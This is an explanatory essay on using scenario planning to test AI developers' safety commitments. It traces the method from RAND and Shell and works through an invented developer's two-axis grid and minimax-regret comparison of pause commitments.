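# Scenario planning for AI developers' safety commitments

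## What is scenario planning, and what would an AI developer use it for?

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several possible futures that matter to the decision, then check how a proposed plan would fare in each. US military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in the 1970s. At least one leading AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now bases some of its safety commitments on scenarios.

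### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test plans, not to forecast what will happen or how likely an event is.

A forecaster asked when AI systems will be able to do most of the work of AI research might say there is a 40% chance of it by the end of 2028 (an invented number). After enough such forecasts, anyone can check how accurate she is. A scenario planner would instead describe several situations that could exist by then and work out what a safety commitment would achieve in each, which doesn't require agreement on the 40%. Suppose the most careful company has promised to pause until its safeguards are ready. If it alone has such a system and its nearest rival is a year behind, pausing gives it up to a year for safety work but shrinks its lead. If four companies have such systems and two guard them badly, the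 pause may simply let the careless companies get ahead.

The size of the leader's advantage is one driving factor, meaning something outside the planner's control that shapes the outcome. A driving factor for one planner may be under another's control, as Corin Katzke points out in a 2024 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. For instance, a single AI company cannot set international safety standards, but governments acting together can.

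Scenario planning is meant for deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. In *Scenarios*, his account of planning at Shell, Pierre Wack (1985) used his own managers to explain how this differs from ordinary risk. They routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration without knowing what lay under the ground, but they had geological theory and comparable rock structures to go on, and they could spread the risk. When Wack's team gave them a set of scenarios about the oil market, they had no comparable theory or evidence to reason with and could not use the scenarios.

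### From RAND to Shell to the consultants

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn worked as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. There he began writing stories about the future as if people living in it had written them, and he adopted the word "scenario" for these stories. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to social questions and public policy.

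Wack, then an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and wanted to try it on a business. Shell based its plans on forecasts at the time. Wack objected that forecasts are right often enough for managers to rely on them, because they work as long as tomorrow resembles today, but they fail at turning points, when a company most needs a warning. As an example, he cited five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% the following year, when it actually shrank by 1.8%.

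His first attempt, around 1970, looks much like the method in today's textbooks. He took two uncertainties that Shell faced in France, how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would liberalise its oil rules, and combined them into four potential scenarios. He was dissatisfied, writing that combining obvious uncertainties produced only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". But the exercise led him to the better question of which parts of the future are really uncertain and which will follow from events that have already happened. He illustrated this with monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, an observer knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares some days after that.

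Most of the later success at Shell came from this distinction. Wack's team studied the oil-producing countries one by one and concluded that several would soon do better by holding production back, so a supply squeeze was coming whatever else happened. In September 1972 the team showed top management one family of scenarios in which the squeeze arrived and another in which it did not. One scenario in the second family required three miracles at once. The first was that prospectors would find enough new oil in every province, when Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each individual province. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the presentation. In 1973 he rebuilt the scenarios to change how managers pictured their own business, and the oil embargo that October persuaded the doubters.

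The 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, about two years off. That error matters less if, as Harvard Business Review (2013) argues, Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. The Shell story is also a single case, told by the man who ran the exercise.

Wack published one other two-by-two matrix, which sorted oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much oil revenue they could usefully spend, but it produced no scenarios. Thomas Chermack, who discusses both matrices in *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, adds that no notes survive to explain how Wack picked the two factors for the French one. So the two-axis grid, in which planners cross two very important and very uncertain factors to make four scenarios, has a weaker claim to be "the Shell method" than people often assume. Peter Schwartz did more than Wack to spread it. He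 took over scenario planning at Shell in 1982 and co-founded a consulting firm, Global Business Network, in California in 1987. By 1998 the firm had nearly a hundred clients, including IBM, AT&T and the government of Singapore.

### The problem an AI developer faces

Safeguards take time to build. A developer needs filters that block dangerous requests, security that stops thieves from copying a model, and people who can test both. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of protections before the models that would need them were ready. A developer therefore has to choose its safeguards, and decide what to promise about them, before it knows most of the facts that would determine the right choice.

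An AI developer does not know how capable its future models will be. In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. This threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one document is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Still, the company was making an important safety decision about models it had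 not yet built.

An AI developer also doesn't know which safety methods will work. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is Anthropic's main statement of how it will handle catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

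Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while its competitors continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Governments are just as hard to predict. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include outside evaluators working inside AI companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without people in the loop. Amodei cannot know whether any legislature will pass it. Meanwhile, Anthropic has acted alone on some points. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the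 company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. How much such a pause achieves will depend partly on what other developers do, as in the invented example of the four companies.

### What a developer can promise

A safety commitment is a developer's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit risk. Developers make several kinds, which differ mainly in what has to happen before they apply.

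An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model could talk a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, the developer promises to offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer also promises to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get at them. If it cannot do both, it must not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks that people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept this, because the second group expects that developers will have to do little more than some testing.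 Anthropic published the first corporate framework of this general kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed.

An if-then commitment in this form applies whatever competitors do, while a contingent commitment applies only in a named scenario. One contingent commitment in Anthropic's current policy applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case Anthropic promises to hold back development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Since the November filing, the condition about Anthropic's own models is no longer remote. The condition about competitors is harder to assess because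 companies do not show each other their unreleased work, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

Developers also set public goals that they grade themselves on but do not treat as binding. Anthropic lists its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match everything found by the outsiders it pays for such discoveries. It was only moderately confident of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September. Anthropic chose the measure and graded the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit,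 but a public target with a deadline at least lets outsiders see if it is missed.

Each of these promises could fail in some futures. An if-then commitment is worth little if the tests fail to detect the capability, and a contingent one may never apply if the developer cannot tell what its rivals have. A company can also meet a public goal and find that it was the wrong goal. A developer needs some idea of the futures in which its promise would have to hold before it can take up the separate question of how tightly it should bind itself.

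### Why not just forecast?

Katzke's case for scenarios begins with the claim that a developer can't get good forecasts of AI progress. If it could, it could plan around the most likely outcome and keep a reserve for surprises. He first cites a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues. The experts disagreed so widely that most of them had to be wrong on many questions, and their answers shifted with the wording. Grace and colleagues warned against treating the results as a reliable guide to the truth.

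People who are good at forecasting in general did not do much better. They usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, and many questions about advanced AI have no set of similar things to draw on. Katzke cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where one analysis found that the forecasts narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic reached a more favorable result with a different set of AI questions on the same site, finding a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecasts therefore showed some skill, but not much to base a safety plan on.

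The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record on other topics, had incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate and thousands of forecasts, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had still not converged. Such persistent disagreement is close to the definition of deep uncertainty.

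I would put less weight on the step from there to scenarios, which Convergence Analysis presents as a recommendation rather than a finding.

 

Scenarios don't necessarily lead to better decisions just because forecasts are weak. The experts who disagree about probabilities are often the same people who choose what goes into the scenarios. The forecasting record Katzke cites also stops before 2024, and forecasters have had more practice on AI since then.

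Katzke regards scenario planning and forecasting as complementary. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but he expects most strategies to work in some and fail in others. The planner then has to ask which group of scenarios is more likely, which is a narrower question for forecasters than "what will happen with AI?". In the invented example, the developer would want to know how likely it is that several companies reach automated research within a few months of each other, because how well its promise to pause works depends on whether they do.

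## How is a two-axis scenario grid built?

In a two-axis grid, each of the two driving factors can turn out in two opposite ways, and planners write a scenario for each of the four combinations. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations on scenario building and regretted that the two-axis grid was so dominant that most practitioners did not know about the others. They understood its appeal, since it is fairly sophisticated yet easy to use, but they thought it almost impossible to fully capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

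According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK Government Office for Science, a scenario workshop needs at least eight to twelve people and four or five hours. Much can go wrong before the participants start writing scenarios.

### Start with a decision and a date

GO-Science tells teams to agree on a question first and use it to frame every later exercise. In its transport example, a team that asks about the future of the car will probably miss wider changes in how people get around, while a team that asks about "mobility" will catch more of them but may find the project hard to manage. For an AI developer, "What will AI look like in 2028?" is too broad, because almost any factor could matter to the answer. The invented developer in this section asks a narrower question in December 2026, which is what it should promise about safeguards on the models it will build over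 the next 18 months.

Eighteen months is very short for this method. GO-Science wants scenarios to look at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. The time horizon changes which factors are uncertain. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of AI chips up to mid-2028 depends largely on factories that already exist or are under construction. Over ten years, almost any level of supply is possible. A longer horizon would give the developer more varied scenarios, but they would reveal little about the models covered by its promises, which will be obsolete by then.

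### List the factors and score them

Next, the team lists driving factors. GO-Science suggests going through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental causes of change, which should keep a team of engineers from listing only technical ones. It also recommends stating which way each factor is moving, so "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy".

The list of factors depends on who takes part. *Advancing a Responsible Future Quantum Internet* (van der Enden, Profitiliotis and Croese, 2025) describes a scenario project on networks that would let quantum computers share information. The project collected nearly 200 signs of change and grouped them into 14 factors. But all the participants belonged to the quantum field and, according to the paper, probably favored the technology's success. An AI developer that invites only its own staff has the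 same problem, and any factor they don't think of won't be scored.

UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, suggests rating each factor from 1 to 5 for impact and for certainty, and discussing the ratings until the group agrees. The invented developer scores uncertainty instead of certainty and multiplies that score by the impact score.

| Driving factor | Importance | Uncertainty | Product |
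|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Strength of rivals' safeguards | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Reliability of safety tests | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Regulation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Chip supply | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Customer demand | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A team that used UNDP's certainty ratings without reversing them would rank the most predictable factors too high. Even without that mistake, the products are less exact than they look. If one persuasive colleague gets the uncertainty score for regulation raised from 4 to 5, regulation ties for second place. If she gets the score for safety tests lowered from 4 to 3, they drop to fourth. The scores are good enough to rule out customer demand as an axis, but not precise enough to choose between top factors with similar products.

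UNDP's test of uncertainty also has a weakness. It counts a factor as fairly certain if most of the team agrees on how it will develop, but people who work together can agree and be wrong, as many of Shell's managers were about oil before the 1973 embargo. UNDP warns against treating a factor as certain just because it fits current trends.

### Factors that stay off the axes

Suppose someone adds a seventh factor, that criminals and foreign governments will try to steal the developer's model weights. The team gives it 5 for importance and 1 for uncertainty. The product of 5 puts it at the bottom of the table, below customer demand.

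Attempted theft of the model's weights would make a bad axis, because two of the four scenarios would have to describe a world in which nobody tries it, and no one on the team believes that will happen. But the team can't drop the factor either, because a promise that ignores theft could fail in any of the four futures. UNDP recommends writing important, near-certain factors into the scenarios as background, and GO-Science advises acting on them now. The developer should do both by improving its security today and including attempted theft in all four scenarios, where it plays the same role as the monsoon rain in Wack's example.

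The developer's own decisions don't belong on an axis either. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios, describes scenario planning as a way to handle outcomes that depend on unpredictable factors outside the decision-maker's control. If a developer used its own spending on safeguards as an axis, it would spend a lot in half the grid and very little in the other half. The team would probably conclude that spending more is better, which it could have argued without any scenarios. It would also have used one of its two axes on something the developer can decide for itself.

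Not everyone limits the ranking to external factors. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a practical guide to Peter Schwartz's version of the method, lets a group rank internal and external factors together when its main problem seems to be local. That may suit a small organization trying to understand itself, but not a company that wants to test a promise, because the company's own behavior would then be part of both the promise and the test.

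Control is a matter of degree. A developer can't set its rivals' safeguards, but it can publish its own methods for them to copy or lobby for a law that binds everyone. GO-Science's *Driver Mapping* worksheet includes an optional exercise near the end in which participants map how much influence their organization has over each factor. For an AI developer, this exercise should come before the scoring.

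### Choose two axes and define their ends

The pace of capability gains is clearly the first axis. Rivals' safeguards and the reliability of safety tests both scored 20, so choosing the second axis takes judgment. The developer chooses rivals' safeguards, partly because it can pay to improve its own tests. Someone else could reasonably choose the tests, since every if-then commitment depends on them.

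Workshops often choose the axes by voting. In the UK government's facilitation worksheet for scenario workshops, participants sort the possible axes into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant one in each. Taking one from each category should keep the axes independent, so that the world's position on one doesn't reveal its position on the other. The invented developer's axes would pass, since one is about technology and the other is about how companies behave. They could still be linked, because fast progress may leave rivals less time to build safeguards. UNDP also asks for independent axes, but it treats influence over other factors as a sign of high impact, so its scoring tends to favor factors that are hard to keep separate.

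Each axis then needs two poles, or opposite ends. In *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, Chermack prefers poles that differ in kind, with three or four short descriptions each. He warns that absolutes such as "yes" and "no" easily lead to a good scenario, a bad one and a status quo. One of his grids was for an environmental company that wanted to expand in California's water market. Its competition axis ran from a few big, well-funded firms that offered a full service to many specialized firms with little capital. It isn't obvious which end the company should hope for, so it has a reason to think hard about both. Chermack bases his advice on long experience of running workshops, not on an experiment.

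The UK government's worksheet has a less helpful example, in which one corner is plainly the best and the opposite corner the worst. One axis runs from a short pandemic with fast vaccines to a long one with disorganized responses, and the other runs from international cooperation to nationalism. A grid like this makes it easy to settle on a scenario in the middle. Planners used to write a best case, a worst case and something in between, but Bishop and colleagues explain that this went out of use because clients almost always picked the middle one.

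The invented developer could fall into this trap too, since "slow progress, strong safeguards" sounds like the good corner. It tries to avoid this by describing its poles in detail:

- **Slow progress:** A new generation of models arrives about once a year. People still choose the research questions and check the results, and most gains come from making models cheaper and more reliable.
- **Fast progress:** A new generation arrives about every three months. AI systems take most research projects from idea to result, and the developer has weeks to test each model instead of months.
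- **Strong safeguards:** Every close rival blocks dangerous requests, protects its weights from criminal gangs and lets outsiders check both.
- **Weak safeguards:** At least one close rival fails to do this.

One careless company is enough to put a future at the weak pole, because an attacker needs only one model to misuse. If the developer had described the average rival instead, a future with three careful companies and one careless one might have been placed at the strong pole.

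### Write the four scenarios

Crossing the two axes gives the invented developer this grid:

| | Strong safeguards at every close rival | Weak safeguards at one or more close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | New models arrive about once a year, and all the leading companies protect them well. Customers can hardly tell the products apart, so the companies compete on price. With no recent disaster to point to, safety teams struggle to defend their budgets. | New models arrive about once a year, but one rival's filters are easy to get around, and criminals use its model for fraud and hacking. The developer has time to improve its own safeguards. It loses customers who find them annoying, and the harm it refuses to help with happens anyway. |
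| **Fast progress** | New models arrive every three months, and every close rival waits for outside testers before releasing one. There are too few testers, so a queue builds up. Meanwhile, the companies use their untested models internally to build the next ones. | New models arrive every three months, and one rival releases each of its own as soon as training ends. Medical research speeds up, but so do cyberattacks. The developer often finishes a safeguard after the model it was meant for is already out of date. |

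GO-Science warns that workshops drift toward utopias and dystopias, and suggests asking about the downside of a pleasant future and the upside of a grim one. So the safety teams have a hard time in the first scenario, and medical research speeds up in the last. GO-Science also asks for vivid names that don't favor any scenario, but these are hard to find. One of the four scenarios in its own project on a net-zero Britain had the negative-sounding name "Atomised Society". The invented developer keeps the plain labels.

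Another problem is that the government worksheet gives each group only 15 minutes per scenario. That may be enough to list the features of a future, but hardly enough to work out how it came about. Whoever writes up the scenarios has to do that afterwards, and will make many choices that the workshop never discussed. For example, the invented workshop might have agreed on "too few testers" without asking why nobody had trained more.

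### Name the signposts

The last step is to choose signposts, which are observable events that show which scenario is arriving. Bishop and colleagues describe how IBM used them in a planning technique that it sold to clients. A team of scientists worked backwards from several scenarios to the breakthroughs that each would require. IBM told clients to watch for each breakthrough and have a plan ready for when it came, rather than try to make it happen, since even the most capable client could contribute little.

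For the pace of progress, the invented developer might choose as its warning sign two consecutive model generations arriving less than four months apart. It should track its own unreleased models as well as public ones, because companies use models internally before releasing them, so release dates alone would give a late warning. For rivals' safeguards, the warning sign might be an outside tester getting past a close rival's filters with publicly known methods, or a rival's stolen weights appearing online.

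These two signposts can show that safeguards are weak, but safeguards could still be weak if neither appears. Perhaps nobody has tested the rival's filters, or the thieves have kept the weights to themselves. To conclude that safeguards are strong, the developer needs positive evidence, such as a published outside audit of every close rival. Without it, the developer should admit that it doesn't know which column of the grid it is in.

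### A published case: five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, spent eight months on Advanced AI: Possible Futures, a set of scenarios for policymakers, and finished it in April 2025.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios on two axes. The first is whether automated research quickly leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI development or several compete. The axes give four combinations, but there are five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

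The numbers don't match because the grid didn't produce the scenarios. On its methodology page, the think tank says it wanted a method that could go "beyond simple two-axis frameworks". It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become, and chip supply because it matters mainly through its effect on progress. The invented developer could have removed chip supply from its own list for the same reason, regardless of the factor's score.

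One rejected factor was whether a leading company would cross a threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards in place, which in theory should force it to pause. The think tank doubted that this would change much, because the company might find a way to carry on. A policymaker could reasonably have put this factor on an axis, since it is an outside event for them, but the company should address it in its plan because it is the company's own decision.

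The think tank turned each of the nine remaining factors into a yes-or-no question with a definite test. For example, a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors, and "automated AI R&D" means AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

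The team discarded some combinations because they were nearly contradictory. For example, it ruled out having both a clear front-runner and a US lead over China of less than a year, unless there was an international agreement. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, but that reasoning doesn't cover a Chinese front-runner.

The team made other cuts for editorial reasons. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It said these futures were not unlikely, but it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but a reader who skips the methodology could mistake the omission for a finding that open models lead to disaster.

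Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The think tank deliberately invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation, which protected its independence but also excluded people who had seen unreleased models. Arms Race originally led to open conflict. After some feedback that the rival powers might settle into a long standoff instead, the team kept both outcomes as separate endings. It decided not to say how likely any of the ten was.

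The two axes help readers find their way around scenarios that the team built by other means. Planners differ over what axes are for, even when they work in the same office. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) draws on two years of observing professional futurists at a Dutch government research institute. Sharing axes didn't bring the futurists' views of the future into line, although textbooks suggest it would. They used the axes in three ways: as a backbone, a foundation or a building scaffold. A team that treats the axes as a scaffold will usually remove them once the scenarios are finished, but it can't do that if the scenarios rest on them as a foundation. A team should agree on how it is using the axes before it argues about their poles.

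The Plateau scenario also shows that one position on the grid can include very different outcomes. Its two endings follow the same story until 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out, but by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and widely available. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later another company releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Outsiders remove its protections that December, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A developer deciding whether to publish its own weights would learn more from comparing these two endings than from knowing that both belong to a future of gradual progress.

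## How does a grid test a safety commitment?

To test a safety commitment, planners imagine that one scenario has come true, then work out what the developer would do to keep its promise and what would follow. They repeat this for the other three scenarios. Goodwin (2019) explains in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning* that planners often compare the scenarios to a wind tunnel because they show how a plan performs under different conditions before anyone has to rely on it.

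### Walking a promise through four futures

GO-Science allows an hour and a half to two hours for the exercise. Each group takes one scenario, treats it as fact, and judges whether each option is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups then combine their verdicts in a table. The team takes forward options that work in every scenario and revises those that work in none. It can turn an option that works in only some scenarios into a contingency plan, or modify it until it works in more.

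GO-Science tells groups not to change a scenario to make an option work better. An AI company's staff who liked the idea of pausing might be tempted to assume, for example, that the careless rival would soon become more careful. DPMC, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warns of confirmation bias and suggests asking what might "break" the policy. The people who drafted a commitment are probably poorly placed to answer that question.

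*Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a real test of this kind. The UK's Environment Agency had written "statements of intent", such as collecting real-time data from networked sensors, and wanted to know which to prioritize. It tested them in a two-hour workshop against four scenarios from an earlier government project on wireless technology. Borrowing scenarios saves a lot of work, but it tests a plan only against the uncertainties the earlier project focused on.

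The official labels don't quite suit safety commitments. GO-Science's handbook uses "redundant" where its blank template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work", and these are different problems. A promise to withhold models with a certain dangerous capability is redundant if no model ever gets that capability, but it is little burden to keep. Other promises could leave the world worse off than if the developer had promised nothing, so a developer should also have a "harmful" label.

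The invented developer from the last section starts with two candidates:

- **Unconditional pause:** It stops training and releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards aren't ready, whatever its rivals do.
- **Public goals:** It publishes dated targets for its safeguards and grades itself on them, but does not promise to pause.

The unconditional pause does well if every close rival has strong safeguards. When progress is slow, the developer's safeguards are usually ready in time, so it seldom has to stop. When progress is fast, it stops often but loses little ground, because its rivals are waiting for outside testers anyway. Public goals are tolerable when progress is slow. When it is fast, the developer misses its targets but releases its models regardless, which gives attackers the one company with weak safeguards that they need.

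Pausing has worse consequences if a close rival has weak safeguards. If progress is slow, some customers move to that rival and the harm happens anyway. A six-month pause during fast progress leaves the developer two generations behind. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to pause alone, saying that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

So public goals do badly in the fast/strong scenario, and the unconditional pause may be harmful in fast/weak. Following GO-Science's advice, the developer turns the pause into a contingency plan, which gives it a third candidate, the contingent pause. Under this commitment, it pauses only if every close rival's safeguards are strong, and otherwise just pursues its public goals.

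### From verdicts to regret

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) says that planners usually record their verdicts informally, with ticks and crosses. But ticks and crosses can't show whether a large benefit in one scenario is worth a small harm in another. The invented developer therefore gives each outcome a loss from 0 to 10, where lower is better. The loss includes the harm that AI does and any damage to the developer's ability to reduce that harm.

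| Loss | Slow/strong | Slow/weak | Fast/strong | Fast/weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional pause** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Public goals** | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| **Contingent pause, rivals read correctly** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The contingent pause has the same losses as the unconditional pause when rivals are careful, and the same losses as public goals when one of them isn't.

Regret is how much worse a choice does in a scenario than the best available choice would have done there. In slow/weak the lowest loss is 3, so the unconditional pause, with a loss of 4, has a regret of 1. The other regrets follow in the same way:

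| Regret | Slow/strong | Slow/weak | Fast/strong | Fast/weak | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional pause** | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 8 − 6 = 2 | **2** |
| **Public goals** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 6 − 6 = 0 | **5** |
| **Contingent pause, rivals read correctly** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. It is attractive under deep uncertainty because it doesn't require anyone to say how likely each scenario is. Climate researchers use it for the same reason. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to emissions policies across 100 model structures, and sums up the idea in the question "how much better could we have done?"

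A simpler rule is to compare each option's worst loss. By that rule, public goals beat the unconditional pause, because their worst loss is 7 and the pause's is 8. But in the scenario where the pause loses 8, none of the three promises would have lost less than 6, while in the scenario where public goals lose 7, a pause would have lost only 2. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes the worst-loss rule as often too conservative.

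Minimax regret has a weakness too, because adding a bad option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone suggests that the developer give up advanced models for good and sell only security tools, with losses of 9, 9, 9 and 2. This option's worst regret is 7, so nobody would choose it. But it reduces the lowest loss in fast/weak to 2, which raises the unconditional pause's regret there from 2 to 6. The worst regret of public goals is still 5, so they now beat the unconditional pause, although neither promise has changed. The developer should therefore include only options it would seriously consider.

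A single number for each outcome also hides trade-offs. A team could score safety, revenue and other criteria separately, but Goodwin calculates that comparing four options on four criteria in four scenarios takes 68 judgments, including the weights. He tested a shortcut that ranks the options instead of scoring them, and in 250,000 simulated decisions it did well at picking the same option as the full method. The simulations don't show that either method leads to good decisions in real life. Ranks wouldn't work for this example, because the result depends on how much worse 7 is than 2.

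### If the developer misreads its rivals

The contingent pause has no regret only if the developer always knows whether its rivals' safeguards are strong. Suppose the developer misjudges this with probability *q*. In fast/strong, its loss is then 7 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise, so its expected loss is 2(1 − *q*) + 7*q* = 2 + 5*q*. Subtracting the best loss, 2, leaves an expected regret of 5*q*.

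| Scenario | Loss if read correctly | Loss if misread | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow/strong | 2 | 3 | *q* |
| Slow/weak | 3 | 4 | *q* |
| Fast/strong | 2 | 7 | 5*q* |
| Fast/weak | 6 | 8 | 2*q* |

The contingent pause has a worst expected regret of 5*q*. The unconditional pause has a worst regret of 2 no matter how often the developer misreads its rivals, so the contingent pause is better only if *q* is below 0.4. A developer that is wrong 10% of the time should prefer the contingent pause, with a worst expected regret of 0.5. A developer that is wrong half the time should prefer the unconditional pause, because the contingent pause would have a worst expected regret of 2.5.

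Being right more than 60% of the time is harder than it may seem, because rivals' unreleased work is hidden and the invented developer often won't be able to tell whether they are being careful. What it does then depends on how its promise is worded. For example, Anthropic aims its competitor-contingent commitments at situations where it "can be confident" that other developers are following its recommendations. If the invented developer words its promise this way, it won't pause when in doubt. Suppose its rivals are careful, but it can get convincing evidence of this only half the time. It will then wrongly carry on in the other half, so it will be right no more often than if it had tossed a coin.

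Treating careful rivals as careless can add up to 5 points of regret, while the opposite mistake adds at most 2. The developer could therefore reverse the burden of proof and promise to pause unless it has clear evidence that a close rival's safeguards are weak. If it never noticed a careless rival, it would pause every time and have the same worst regret as with the unconditional pause. With these numbers, the reversed promise has no higher a worst regret than the unconditional pause as long as the developer mistakes careful rivals for careless ones no more than 40% of the time. But a company that loses money by pausing has a reason to find such evidence, so it would be better for someone else to judge it.

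Better information about rivals would help with either wording. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating how they would respond to a standard set of scenarios and what would trigger each response. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own trigger was met.

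The registry could show the invented developer what its rivals intend to do, but the developer would still need outside audits to learn whether their safeguards work. Mengesha also acknowledges that organizations might file detailed plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out.

### One disputed number

The most disputable number in the table is probably the 8 for pausing alone in fast/weak. Lawfare argues that a single company pausing would accomplish little, and quotes Anthropic's view that it "would change who the front-runner is". *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. It describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops improving its models' capabilities for three months, puts all its resources into safety and lets outsiders verify the pause. According to the post, this might put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind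 to do the same, and companies further behind could not catch up much in that time.

The author calls this highly speculative, and one commenter replied that a global pause was very unlikely to follow. The argument about catching up is also weaker in the invented fast scenarios, where three months is enough for a new generation of models. But nobody has tried pausing alone, so someone could reasonably believe it would do much less damage than 8.

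Suppose the loss is 4. The best loss in fast/weak is now 4 instead of 6, so the regrets change:

- **Unconditional pause:** The regrets are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the worst is 1.
- **Public goals:** The regrets are 1, 0, 5 and 2, so the worst is still 5.
- **Contingent pause:** The expected regrets are *q*, *q*, 5*q* and 2(1 − *q*).

In fast/weak, the contingent pause now does worse when the developer reads its rivals correctly. It sees that one of them is careless and carries on, with a loss of 6, when pausing would have cost only 4. It gets the better result only by mistake. As *q* rises, the regret in fast/weak falls but the regret in fast/strong grows. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

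5*q* = 2(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2/7

The worst expected regret is then 10/7, or about 1.43. That is still more than 1, so the unconditional pause is the better choice for every value of *q*. Better information about rivals can't change this, because under the contingent pause's condition the developer now continues in a scenario where it should stop.

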